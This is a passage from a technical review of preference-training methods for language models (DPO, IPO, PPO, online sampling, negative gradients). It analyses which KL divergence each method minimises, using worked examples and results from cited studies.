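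Neither group repeated the comparison with soft labels from a reward model, so the gap between 70.0 and 88.5 is still the best evidence that KL direction matters. It comes from one study of a 2.8-billion-parameter model, with settings that had been tested only on EXO.

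## What the DPO loss minimises under different sampling

The forward-KL proof by Ji and colleagues does not cover ordinary DPO, which has only two responses and one verdict. The ordinary DPO loss measures how well the policy predicts verdicts, averaged over the pairs in the data, and is not a divergence between two distributions over responses. The policy it favours can therefore depend on those pairs. If the pairs are fresh samples from the policy itself, the gradient of the loss is approximately that of the reverse KL, which RLHF minimises.

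### A KL between verdicts

Take one pair of responses, y and y′. Let p* be the true probability that y wins and p_θ = σ(Δ_θ) the probability that the policy implies, where Δ_θ is the implicit reward of y minus that of y′. If many people judge this pair, the average DPO loss is

−p*·log p_θ − (1 − p*)·log(1 − p_θ) = KL(p*‖p_θ) + constant

Each of the two distributions in this KL has only two outcomes, a win for y or a win for y′. If y really wins 70% of the time and the policy implies 60%, the KL is 0.02 nats. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, write the whole loss as a sum over pairs, with each pair weighted by n, the number of times it occurs in the data:

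L = Σ n(y, y′)·KL(p*‖p_θ) + constant

Gopalan and colleagues call DPO a "reverse-KL" projection, but their formula puts the true distribution first, an order most of the literature calls forward KL. Ji and colleagues use the same order, but they compare whole distributions over responses, while Gopalan and colleagues compare preference verdicts on single pairs. Correctly predicting the verdicts on a pair determines the ratio of the two responses' probabilities, relative to the reference model, but not their sum.

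Most stored pairs have only one verdict, so the loss uses 1 in place of p*. No finite margin then minimises the loss, and β no longer determines where training should stop. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, compare this to logistic regression on data that a classifier can separate perfectly, where predictions grow towards infinity. A squared loss avoids the problem by setting a finite target for the margin. In real DPO runs, margins stay finite because training is short and verdicts on similar pairs conflict.

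### Responses that the data leave out

Because the loss constrains only ratios, it can be at its minimum for a policy that hardly ever gives a good answer. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give an example with three possible responses. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never produces the third. The data contain one comparison, in which y₁ beat y₂. If the policy gives y₁ probability a and y₂ probability b, the DPO loss is

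log(1 + (b/a)^β)

This is zero whenever b is zero and a is not, for any positive β. The third response does not appear in the formula, so the policy can give y₃ as much of the remaining probability as it likes. A reward model fitted to the same comparison would make the lead of y₁ over y₂ as large as possible, and in the limit the target distribution puts everything on y₁:

| Policy | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | DPO loss | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
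|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | infinite |
| Target | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Another DPO minimum | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 2.30 | infinite |

The DPO loss is the same for the policy in the last row as for the target, but minimising either forward or reverse KL would rule this policy out. It produces the target's only response just 10% of the time, so its forward KL is worse than the untrained reference model's. It usually gives an answer that the target never gives, which reverse KL penalises.

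Xu and colleagues use the example to prove a general theorem. If PPO exactly optimises a reward model that fits the data as well as possible, the resulting policy also minimises the DPO loss, because the formula for π* turns the reward model into a policy with the same loss. DPO also has other minima, such as the one in the last row, that PPO cannot reach.

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows how to construct such minima whenever the data leave some responses out. The construction starts from any minimum, multiplies the probability of every response in the data by the same factor α, and spreads the remaining probability over the missing responses in any way. This leaves every ratio in the loss unchanged. If the target lies entirely on responses in the data, the forward KL from the target rises by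 log(1/α). Xu and colleagues' policy is the case α = 0.1, which gives the 2.3 nats in the table.

The problem does not require the reference model to give y₃ zero probability. Suppose it produced y₃ once in a thousand answers. The last policy would still have zero DPO loss, but its KL divergence from the reference model would be about 6 nats, compared with 0.7 for a policy that always answers y₁. PPO computes its KL penalty on the policy's own responses, so the penalty would increase as the policy moved towards y₃. PPO could still move the policy there if the reward model scored y₃ very highly, since no comparison constrains that score either.

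The theorem describes which policies minimise the loss, but training need not reach the bad ones. If every response had its own adjustable score, DPO's updates would raise the score of y₁, lower that of y₂ and leave that of y₃ unchanged, so training from this reference model would end at the target. In a neural network, responses share parameters, so an update on one pair can also change the score of a third response. Xu and colleagues saw this in a small synthetic test, where DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23.

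### Restricted policies and the mix of pairs

Calandriello and colleagues prove that under DPO's ideal conditions (full coverage, Bradley-Terry preferences and an unrestricted policy), π* is the only minimum of the loss, however often each response appears in the pairs. When the policy is restricted, the minimum depends on the mix of pairs, even with unlimited data and perfectly accurate preference probabilities.

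Gopalan and colleagues demonstrate this with three responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃, whose rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The reference model assigns each a probability of one third. The policy has one parameter, θ, and its probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so any change that makes y₁ more likely makes y₂ less likely. Suppose that nearly all the data compare y₁ with y₃. The policy can fit the preference for y₁ only by raising θ, which makes y₂, the best response, less likely.

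Their proof assumes a large β, but the effect is easy to calculate for β = 1. The table compares the DPO minimum for several data sets with the policies that minimise the two KL divergences to π*, and J is again the RLHF objective:

| Fit | θ | Chance of the best response | Average reward | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 33% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DPO, only y₁ against y₃ | 1.00 | 9% | 1.85 | 1.58 |
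| DPO, only y₂ against y₃ | −2.00 | 87% | 2.75 | 2.09 |
| DPO, all three pairs equally often | −0.43 | 48% | 2.17 | 2.11 |
| Smallest forward KL | −0.68 | 57% | 2.28 | 2.14 |
| Smallest reverse KL (RLHF) | −1.00 | 66% | 2.42 | 2.15 |

DPO's minimum moves from θ = 1 to θ = −2 as the mix of pairs changes, while the two KL solutions stay fixed. In the first DPO row, training on correct preferences makes the policy worse than the reference model. DPO matches neither KL solution even when all three pairs are equally common, as they would be if drawn from this reference model. An offline DPO run with a restricted policy therefore has no fixed KL direction.

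Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, still trains on the stored data but adds auxiliary variables to the implicit rewards. It confines these variables to directions that, for small departures from the reference model, would not change the RLHF solution. The rewards can then fit the data without pulling the policy away from that solution. In the team's language-model tests, AuxDPO predicted held-out human preferences better than DPO did.

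The mix of pairs also matters when preferences do not come from a single reward scale, or when the loss does not assume that they do. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO with a squared loss, maximises the policy's win rate against the responses in the data, minus the usual KL penalty. Its optimum is proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(w(y)/β), where w(y) is the win rate of y against those responses. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that, under certain conditions, shifting the data towards better responses makes this optimum more concentrated.

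For example, suppose one good response beats another 73% of the time, and they beat a poor third response 99% and 98% of the time, respectively. If all three are equally common in the data, the first response's win rate is 16 percentage points above the second's. If the poor response makes up only 10% of the data and the good ones split the rest equally, the lead is 21 points. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that gives both good responses the same probability, the policy is 4.8 times as likely to produce the first as the second when all three are equally common, and 8.1 times as likely when the poor response is at 10%. The policy here can represent any distribution, so the concentration comes from a change in the target. Concentrated outputs alone are therefore not evidence of a reverse-KL fit.

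### Pairs sampled from the current policy

Fresh pairs from the policy change what the gradient of the loss does. The result is exact for a squared version of the loss:

S = ½·E[(Δ_θ − Δ*)²]

Here Δ* = r(y) − r(y′) is the true reward difference, and both responses come independently from the current policy. To see what S measures, write h(y) = log(π(y)/π*(y)), the policy's error on a response. Since rewards and implicit rewards are both β times a log-ratio to the reference model, plus a constant that cancels, the error on a pair is

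Δ_θ − Δ* = β·(h(y) − h(y′))

Now take the gradient while treating the sampled responses as fixed data, as online DPO does in practice:

∇S = β²·E[(h(y) − h(y′))·(∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y′))]

Multiplying out gives four terms. Because y and y′ are independent, each of the two mixed terms is the average of h times the average of ∇log π. The average of ∇log π over the policy's own samples is always zero, since probabilities have to add up to 1, so the mixed terms vanish. The other two are equal:

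∇S = 2β²·E_π[h(y)·∇log π(y)] = 2β²·∇KL(π‖π*)

The last step again uses the fact that ∇log π averages to zero under π. By the identity that links J to the reverse KL, this gradient is also −2β·∇J, so a gradient descent step on S is a gradient ascent step on the RLHF objective J. The proof requires samples from the current policy, but the policy need not be flexible or close to the target. With stored samples, ∇log π no longer averages to zero, and the remaining terms are also weighted incorrectly.

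*VarGrad* (Richter, Boustati and colleagues, 2020) showed the general form of this result for variational inference, before DPO existed. Half the variance of the log-ratio between two distributions has the same gradient as the KL divergence if the samples come from the distribution being trained. S is β² times the variance of h, so the two results match. The paper also warns that the equality fails if one differentiates through the sampling, because the gradient then has an additional term that moves the policy away from responses on which its error is large.

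Two later papers proved versions of the result for preference training. Tang and colleagues proved it for the penalty KL(π‖π_ref), although their formula omits a factor of 2. Calandriello and colleagues proved that IPO on fresh pairs follows the gradient of a game whose objective is the policy's win rate against a frozen copy of itself, minus the KL penalty. The win rate against the current policy replaces the reward, so the target changes as the policy does.

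Stored pairs can replace fresh ones if each pair is weighted by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) proves that these weights give an unbiased estimate of the online DPO loss, provided that the policy and the reference model can produce the same responses. If the stored pairs came from the reference model, all the weights equal 1 at the first step, so offline DPO begins in the same direction as online DPO.

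Tang and colleagues measured how far an offline penalty departs from the KL divergence it is meant to control. They trained summarisation models on stored pairs and tracked both KL(π‖π_ref) and the squared differences in log-ratio on the stored responses. The two quantities rose and fell together when β was large, but were much less closely related when β was small and the policy moved further from the reference policy.

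### The logistic loss

The result is only approximate for DPO, which uses the logistic loss. The gradient of this loss contains σ(Δ_θ) − σ(Δ*) where the gradient of the squared loss contains Δ_θ − Δ*. When Δ_θ and Δ* are both small, the first expression is about a quarter of the second, so the DPO gradient on fresh pairs is about ½β²·∇KL(π‖π*).

For larger differences in reward, an exact formula derived from Calandriello and colleagues' gradient is easier to interpret. On fresh pairs, DPO makes a response more likely in proportion to the difference between its true win rate against the policy and the win rate predicted from the implicit rewards. This is a policy gradient, like that of REINFORCE, but it uses win rates in place of RLHF's rewards and penalties. Because win rates level off when rewards differ a lot, DPO undervalues large leads. A response that leads by 8 units of reward wins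 hardly more often than one that leads by 4.

Calandriello and colleagues prove that if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, π* is still a point where the online DPO gradient is zero. A restricted policy that cannot reach π* may settle slightly away from the reverse-KL solution. In the example with rewards 2, 3 and 1, DPO on the policy's own pairs settles at θ = −0.87, where the objective J is 2.152. This is nearly the maximum of 2.154, which the RLHF solution reaches at θ = −1.00. All the offline mixes in the table did worse.

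The verdicts must also reflect the size of the reward difference. If a judge always picks the response with the higher score, p* is 1 however small the difference. The gradient is then no longer zero at π*, and the policy becomes more concentrated than the RLHF optimum.

*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) corrects for the logistic loss by changing how pairs are sampled. The loss is least sensitive to errors on pairs where the policy already predicts a large reward difference. PILAF draws some pairs from the policy as usual. For the rest, it samples one response from a version of the policy tilted towards high implicit rewards and the other from a version tilted away from them. This makes pairs with a large predicted difference more frequent by just enough to offset the lower sensitivity. The gradient then matches that of J up to a second-order error in the gap between the predicted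 and true reward differences. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, with a reward model in place of human judges, a simplified version reduced annotation and computation by over 40% when each round of DPO collected new pairs.

On-policy sampling and KL direction are therefore not fully separate explanations. Replacing stored pairs with ones sampled from the current policy, while keeping the DPO loss, also brings the fit closer to the reverse KL. Any improvement in the policy could come from either change.

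### Refitting the two-token policy

The earlier two-token example, in which matching tokens earn 3.89 more reward than mismatched ones, shows the effect of sampling. For each token, the probability of A is 0.5 in the forward-KL solution and about 0.976 in the reverse-KL solution.

Suppose first that the squared loss is fitted to pairs drawn uniformly from the four responses. The policy can only score each token separately, so its score for a first token A has to reflect the average reward of the responses that start with A. Half of those responses end in A and half in B, so A and B have the same average reward. The best fit leaves both tokens at 0.5, which here is also the forward-KL solution.

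Now suppose that the pairs come from a policy that chooses A 60% of the time for each token. A first token A then finds a match 60% of the time and a first token B only 40% of the time, which gives A an average lead of 0.2 × 3.89 = 0.78. The best fit to these samples chooses A with probability σ(0.78), or 0.69. In general, a fit to samples from a policy that chooses A with probability p gives

p_next = σ(3.89·(2p − 1))

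If each round draws new pairs from the latest policy and fits the loss again, the probability of A changes as follows:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.976 |

The limit is the reverse-KL solution. Only the samples change between rounds, while the loss, the rewards and the family of policies stay the same. A policy that started at 0.40 would instead reach the mirror-image solution, where it nearly always writes BB. A policy that started at exactly 0.5 would stay there if the averages were exact, because the reverse KL also has zero gradient at that point. With a finite number of samples, chance would move it towards one solution or the other.

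Stored data can have much the same effect if they are already concentrated. A single fit to samples from a policy that chooses A 90% of the time gives 0.96. The result in this example depends on where the pairs lie, and fresh sampling is one way to change that.

The logistic loss behaves less neatly here because the reward difference, 3.89, is too large for the small-difference approximation. On uniform pairs it also leaves both tokens at 0.5. With small gradient steps on fresh pairs, it takes the policy to a probability of about 0.95 if the starting point is above 0.66. The reverse KL there is 0.68 nats, barely above the minimum of 0.67. From a start of 0.60, the policy drifts back to 0.5. The approximation would put a matching response's chance of winning 0.97 above even, but a probability can be at most 0.5 above even. The pull towards matching tokens is therefore weaker, and from 0.60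 it is not enough to break the tie between AA and BB. Online DPO can thus miss a reverse-KL solution that the squared loss would find from the same start.

These differences shrink as the policy approaches its target π*, so the direction of the fit can have a large effect only while the policy is still far from it. For small errors, the forward KL, the reverse KL and half the variance of the log-ratio agree to second order. If the target gives two responses probability 0.5 each and the policy gives them 0.55 and 0.45, both divergences are 0.0050 nats. If the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the forward KL is 0.51 nats and the reverse KL is 0.37.

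## On-policy sampling and negative gradients tested separately

PPO differs from supervised training on chosen responses in two ways. It learns from fresh samples, and it uses negative gradients, which make bad responses less likely. Tajwar and colleagues tested the two effects separately by comparing methods that have both properties, one or neither, on tasks ranging from a toy problem with a known reward to a language model with 7 billion parameters. Fresh samples and negative gradients each helped when good responses were unlikely under the reference model, and made little difference when good responses were already likely. Tajwar and colleagues call both properties "mode-seeking", so they classify DPO as mode-seeking, while Ji and colleagues classify it as the opposite.

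### The methods and the test of freshness

The study sorts methods by whether they use on-policy sampling, a negative gradient, and sample reuse. Sample reuse means making more than one gradient update on the same response, and it applies only to methods that draw fresh samples.

| Method | On-policy sampling | Sample reuse | Negative gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| REINFORCE | Yes | No | Yes |
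| DPO, IPO | No | Not applicable | Yes |
| Supervised training on chosen responses | No | Not applicable | No |
| Offline reward-weighted regression, offline best-of-N | No | Not applicable | No |
| On-policy reward-weighted regression, on-policy best-of-N | Yes | Yes | No |

Reward-weighted regression (RWR) is supervised training that weights each response in proportion to exp(r/β). Best-of-N draws N responses to a prompt and trains only on the highest-reward one. The offline versions of both methods use a fixed set of responses, while the on-policy versions keep drawing new ones from the policy.

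The experiments also varied how old the samples were within a single method. In the language-model tasks, every gradient update used 64 responses, but the number generated before the updates began could be larger. When the policy generated 64, every update used samples from the current policy. When it generated 256, four updates followed, and the last used samples from a policy three updates old. The loss, the reward model and the number of responses per update stayed the same, unlike in a comparison of PPO with DPO.

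### The ten-token bandit

A bandit problem is reinforcement learning with a single decision. Here the prompt is one token, the response is ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100, and the reward is the average score of those ten tokens. The reference model favours tokens around number 15. There are two reward functions, one that peaks at token 70 and one that peaks at token 20.

According to the study's formulas, a token at the far peak is about an eighth as likely under the reference model as one at the near peak. Over ten tokens, this compounds to a factor of about a billion. The policy, a transformer with 0.9 million parameters, was trained on the true reward, so reward model errors could not affect the results.

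To test whether fresher samples help, the team trained on-policy best-of-N with a fixed total number of samples. Drawing smaller batches more often led to faster learning and a higher reward with both reward functions. Stale samples hurt performance much less when the reward peak was near the initial policy.

To test negative gradients, the team used a fixed data set from the reference model to train with RWR, IPO, best-of-N, and best-of-N with an extra term that lowers the probability of the responses it did not pick. With either reward function, the extra term improved best-of-N substantially and brought it close to IPO. The data and the rest of the loss were identical, so the improvement must come from lowering those probabilities. Because a log-probability can fall without limit, the team stopped applying the term to a response once its probability was below a threshold.

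With the near peak, RWR, which uses no negative gradient, came closer to matching IPO. In a simpler one-token version of that problem, best-of-N beat IPO.

### Response length as the reward

The next three tasks used language models and a reward based on response length. Researchers could measure length exactly, so they could track the true reward while the policy trained against an imperfect reward model.

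| Task | Preferred response | Good responses under the reference model | Effect of fresher samples | DPO against supervised training on chosen responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min Length | The shorter one | Rare | Better | DPO much better |
| Mode Length | The one closer to 203, the average length | Common | Little difference | About equal |
| Skew Length | The shorter one | Rare | Better, with larger gaps | DPO much better |

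The preference data in Min Length resemble the reference model's own responses. In Skew Length, the researchers cut 95% of the responses to short random lengths, so the data cover short responses that the reference model seldom produces. PPO, REINFORCE and RWR all showed the pattern in the table, though some runs with the freshest samples were unstable.

Comparing DPO with supervised training doesn't isolate the negative gradient, because the two methods also differ in how much they can raise a response's probability. If both responses in a pair come from the same source, any given response has only two chances to be drawn, so its share of the chosen responses is at most twice its probability under that source. Supervised training that fits the chosen responses perfectly can therefore at most double the source's probability for any response. Best-of-10 raises the limit to a factor of ten.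 DPO has no such limit, because its target multiplies probabilities by exp(r/β).

When the best responses are rare, supervised training therefore has a much weaker target than DPO. In Min Length, it imitates the shorter of two ordinary responses, while DPO can keep shortening responses until almost nothing is left. Supervised training would do worse than DPO here even if it matched its target exactly. In Mode Length, the reference model already produces good responses, so the weaker target hardly matters.

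Sample reuse had mixed effects. In Min Length, PPO did about as well with eight updates per sample as with one. Best-of-N improved with two updates per sample instead of one, but heavy reuse made it worse. Tajwar and colleagues attribute PPO's tolerance of reuse to its clipping, which excludes samples that no longer match the policy. But clipping can't be the whole explanation, because PPO clips in the same way when it works through a large batch, and stale samples did slow it down in that case.

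### AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback

Two further experiments used ordinary instructions and a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. On the AlpacaFarm benchmark, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote two responses to each prompt, and the gold model picked the better one. Training on fresher samples gave a higher gold reward with both REINFORCE and RWR. Among the offline methods, DPO improved on the reference model more than supervised training did.

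On UltraFeedback, the policy was Mistral-7B and the responses came from other models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. DPO again gained much more than supervised training on the chosen responses. The team did not vary how fresh the samples were in this experiment, so their evidence on fresh samples comes only from models with at most 1.4 billion parameters.

Supervised training made both the chosen and the rejected responses more likely, although it used only the chosen ones, and the margin between them stayed near zero. DPO widened the margin in both experiments, but on AlpacaFarm the chosen responses became less likely.

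*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) finds that preference training can work even when the chosen response is weak, as long as the rejected one is weaker. This is another reason to think that the contrast between the two responses provides information that the chosen response alone does not.

### Combining the two

If the benefits of fresh samples and negative gradients are separate, a method with both should do best. Tajwar and colleagues tested this with online DPO and an online version of IPO. For the length tasks, lower numbers are better:

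| Method | Bandit with far peak, reward | Min Length, final length | Skew Length, final length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO or IPO | 0.82 ± 0.04 | 1.0 ± 0.0 | 11.8 ± 14.0 |
| On-policy RWR | 0.88 ± 0.01 | 65.5 ± 36.7 | 15.8 ± 9.3 |
| PPO | 0.92 ± 0.01 | 20.5 ± 25.4 | 15.8 ± 11.1 |
| Online DPO or IPO | 0.92 ± 0.01 | 1.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

Online DPO or IPO had the best result or tied for it in every column. In Min Length, though, offline DPO reached the same length, and fresh samples only cut training time from 1.3 hours to 0.4. The claim that the benefits add up is based only on the bandit and length tasks, since the team did not run online DPO on AlpacaFarm or UltraFeedback.

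PPO's results are harder to reconcile with the classification. PPO has both properties, yet offline DPO clearly beat it in Min Length and did about as well in Skew Length. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that a contrastive loss gets a stronger, less noisy signal from each batch. PPO also used an adaptive KL penalty, while DPO used a fixed β, so the two methods were not optimizing the same objective.

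### What the lemmas prove

The theoretical part of the study classifies methods as mode-seeking or mode-covering. Lemma 6.1 states that on-policy methods are mode-seeking. For reinforcement learning, the proof consists of the identity that links the RLHF objective to KL(π‖π*). The lemma also covers on-policy weighted-likelihood methods such as RWR, but for these the proof only asserts that they minimise the same loss.

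In general they do not. Suppose that each round of on-policy RWR fits its weighted samples exactly. The first round multiplies the reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β), the second multiplies the result by exp(r/β) again, and after k rounds the policy is

π_k(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(k·r(y)/β)

If β is 1 and two responses differ by one unit of reward, the probability of the better one relative to the other grows by a factor of 2.7 after one round and 20 after three. No penalty stops this growth. Every round is a forward-KL fit, because it trains the policy to imitate reweighted samples. Repeated sampling from the current policy can therefore make outputs more and more concentrated without any reverse-KL fit.

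Lemma 6.3 shows that offline likelihood training with weights F(y) minimises the forward KL from a target proportional to π_ref(y)·F(y). The proof is sound, but that target is π* only when F(y) is proportional to exp(r(y)/β), as in RWR. Best-of-N and supervised training on chosen responses have different targets, with the limits described above.

Lemma 6.2 is the one that bears on DPO. It considers an update that raises log π(y₊) with weight c₁ and lowers log π(y₋) with weight c₂, and asks what the second part adds. Let g₊ and g₋ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities and η the learning rate. For a small step, pushing the rejected response down changes the margin by

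η·c₂·( ‖g₋‖² − g₊·g₋ )

If y₋ is sampled from the policy, g₋ averages to zero and the second term vanishes on average. The first term is positive, so for any chosen response, at least one rejected response makes the whole expression positive.

The lemma shows that there is a data set on which the negative gradient widens the margin, but not that this happens on real preference data. A second part of the lemma guarantees that the chosen response itself gains probability, but only if g₊·g₋ is zero or negative on average.

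More importantly, the margin does not measure how the policy divides probability among several good responses, which is what mode-seeking normally refers to. Tajwar and colleagues acknowledge that contrastive methods do not optimise the reverse KL, but they argue that the probability taken from rejected responses goes disproportionately to whatever the policy already produces most often. That would be a kind of mode-seeking, but the lemma does not prove that it happens.

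The conflict with Ji and colleagues is therefore smaller than the labels suggest. Their theorem is about the end point of a generalised loss, while Lemma 6.2 is about how one update changes a pair's margin. Cal-DPO's analysis showed that both can hold, but neither establishes which KL, if any, ordinary DPO minimises.

### One gradient step in each direction

The usual argument about KL direction assumes that the policy cannot represent its target. Theorem 6.5 drops this assumption. In its setting, every response has its own adjustable score, so both KL directions have the same minimum, and the theorem compares how training approaches it under each. The difference matters because developers usually stop training before it converges.

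Lemma 6.4 gives the size of one gradient step. With q as the target, the change in log π(y), per unit of learning rate and before rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1, is

forward KL: q(y) − π(y)

reverse KL: π(y)·( log(q(y)/π(y)) + KL(π‖q) )

Forward KL looks only at how much probability is missing. Reverse KL multiplies everything by the policy's current probability, so it moves most on responses that the policy already produces. Take two good responses and a bad one, with a policy that mostly gives the bad one:

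| | First good response | Second good response | Bad response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Policy | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Change under forward KL | +0.25 | +0.40 | −0.65 |
| Change under reverse KL | +0.41 | +0.17 | −0.58 |

The two good responses are equally good. Forward KL gives the larger push to the second, which is further from its target. Reverse KL favours the first, because it is already likelier. Repeating the step with a learning rate of 1 makes the difference clearer:

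| Policy | First good response | Second good response | Bad response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, 1 step | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| Reverse KL, 1 step | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| Forward KL, 4 steps | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Reverse KL, 4 steps | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

After four steps, both policies have moved a similar amount of probability away from the bad response, but the reverse-KL policy has overshot the target on the first good response and is still well short of it on the second. More training would correct this. If a developer stopped after four steps, the policy would concentrate on one good answer, even though it could have represented the target perfectly.

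The theorem generalises this in three cases, each comparing two responses. The example belongs to the case where the target gives both responses the same probability and the policy gives both too little. Reverse KL then favours the response that is more likely under the policy more than forward KL does. If the policy instead gives both far too much probability, reverse KL lowers the more likely response relative to the other more strongly than forward KL does. In the third case, the policy gives both the same probability but the target gives one a higher probability, and reverse KL separates them faster. The proof of this case requires the policy's probability to exceed a value between the two target probabilities.

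This condition fails when good responses are rare, which is when fresh samples helped most in the experiments. Suppose there are only two responses, and the policy gives the good one a probability of 0.001 while the target gives it 0.9. With exact gradients, forward KL raises the good response's log-probability by 0.90 per unit of learning rate, while reverse KL raises it by only 0.009. The theorem therefore does not explain the study's main experimental result.

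Finite sampling is a better explanation. The forward-KL formula uses an exact average over the target, but an offline method has to estimate that average from stored responses, which may include hardly any good ones if good responses are rare. An on-policy method can reach good responses in stages. In the bandit, a response gets partial reward for each token near the peak, so the policy shifts a little towards the peak and its next samples come from closer to it.

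### Later tests of sampling and KL direction

*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) varied the KL direction and the source of the samples independently in distillation, where a small "student" model learns to match the next-token probabilities of a larger "teacher". Because the teacher supplies a probability for every possible token, either KL direction can be used with text from either model. The main experiments trained students with 1 billion parameters on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions.

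The student's own samples gave no consistent advantage. The best average accuracy was 72% with text from the student and 73% with the teacher's. Forward KL scored between 71% and 73% regardless of text source or learning rate, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72% and did better with text from the student. Piskorz and colleagues explain this with the same gradients as in Lemma 6.4, where reverse KL gives almost no signal on tokens the student hardly ever produces.

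Fresh samples did help on a harder version of the arithmetic task, raising accuracy by 10 to 15% under both KL directions, so that benefit cannot come from the direction. But distillation is an easier problem than preference training, because the student can learn what a good continuation looks like from the teacher's probabilities instead of having to find one by trial and error.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared four methods that covered every combination of on-policy or offline sampling, with or without a negative gradient. Tajwar and colleagues had studied the same two properties. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions and measured how much of its earlier ability it lost. One of the methods was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which is related to PPO. It samples several responses to each prompt and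 compares each response's reward with the group's average.

| | Negative gradient | No negative gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh samples | GRPO | REINFORCE on correct responses only |
| Stored responses | SimPO | Supervised training |

The two methods in each row behaved alike, so the negative gradient did not matter in this experiment. The methods with fresh samples forgot less than those without, and they reached the same accuracy on the new task while staying closer to the original model in KL divergence.

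Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that fresh data reduces forgetting without any negative gradient. In supervised training, the model forgot much less when it generated new training responses at the start of each epoch. They attribute the benefit to mode-seeking, but in their simulations the advantage of reverse KL, the mode-seeking objective, depended on the policy's shape. When the policy was a curve with one peak, reverse KL lost more of the old skill than forward KL, 0.70 against 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. With two peaks, reverse KL lost almost none of it and forward KL lost 0.12.

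The distillation study's results conflict with the finding on forgetting. With the KL direction and learning rate held fixed, the source of the samples had little effect. Scores on other tasks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower learning rate and fell by 11 to 14 points at the higher one.

### Later tests of the negative gradient

Researchers also disagree about whether the negative gradient causes mode-seeking. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems using only their own correct answers or only their own incorrect ones. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right.

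With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training only on correct answers improved pass@1 but reduced variety, and pass@k was worse than before this training for k above 8. Training only on incorrect answers improved pass@k at every k up to 256 and kept variety close to the original level. Lowering the probability of incorrect answers therefore left the outputs less concentrated than raising the probability of correct ones did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if negative gradients caused mode-seeking.

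The two objectives in this experiment are the same, because one maximises the probability of a correct answer, the other minimises the probability of an incorrect one, and the two probabilities add up to 1. With unlimited fresh samples, both would give identical updates. Zhu and colleagues drew eight answers per problem and made several updates on each batch. The difference in variety must therefore come from finite samples, stale samples and other details of the updates.

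The same reasoning applies to on-policy training in general. When samples come from the current policy, subtracting a baseline from the rewards leaves the average gradient unchanged, so the negative gradient affects only the noise. With stored responses, the average gradient does change, and lowering the probability of responses changes the final policy. A negative gradient therefore has a different effect in DPO than in PPO, although the classification table marks both "yes".

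Noise can still matter a lot in practice, and the evidence on its effect is mixed. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that RAFT, which trains only on the model's own correct answers, matches or beats PPO and repeated rounds of DPO. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) found the opposite for code verifiers, which are models that pick the correct program from several candidates. They started from GRPO and removed one component at a time, using the same number of gradient updates for every method. Replacing GRPO with RAFT, which removes the negative examples, lowered accuracy by about 12.6 points at each of three model sizes.

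Replacing GRPO with offline DPO lowered scores by 23.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters and by 6.7 points at 14 billion. Venkatkrishna and colleagues conclude that on-policy training matters less as models grow. However, the smallest DPO model gave a readable answer only 43% of the time, so much of the 23.3-point gap comes from unreadable output. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of on-policy sampling, because switching from GRPO to DPO changed the loss too.

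A version of GRPO that made several updates on each batch of samples is a closer test of sample freshness, because it used the same loss as the fully on-policy version. It trailed that version by 5.4 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 9.6 at 7 billion and 5.3 at 14 billion. This difference did not shrink steadily with model size, so something else probably explains most of why the gap between DPO and GRPO narrowed.

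## What pushing down rejected responses does to the rest

A policy's probabilities add up to 1, so when training makes a rejected response less likely, other responses must become more likely. The probability spreads over the alternatives if the policy often produces the rejected response, but goes mostly to the policy's most likely responses if it almost never does. Rejected responses in stored pairs are often unlikely under the policy because people or other models wrote them. DPO can therefore concentrate the policy's probability, although the forward-KL account predicts that DPO spreads it out.

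### One update on four responses

Language models turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function. Each response j has a score z_j, known as a logit, and its probability is

p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

Real models do this once per token, but whole responses make a simpler example. To lower response l, training takes a gradient step down log p_l, which equals z_l − log Σ_k exp(z_k). The slope of this expression is 1 − p_l with respect to z_l and −p_j with respect to any other logit. A step of size η therefore changes the logits by

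response l: −η(1 − p_l)

every other response j: +η·p_j

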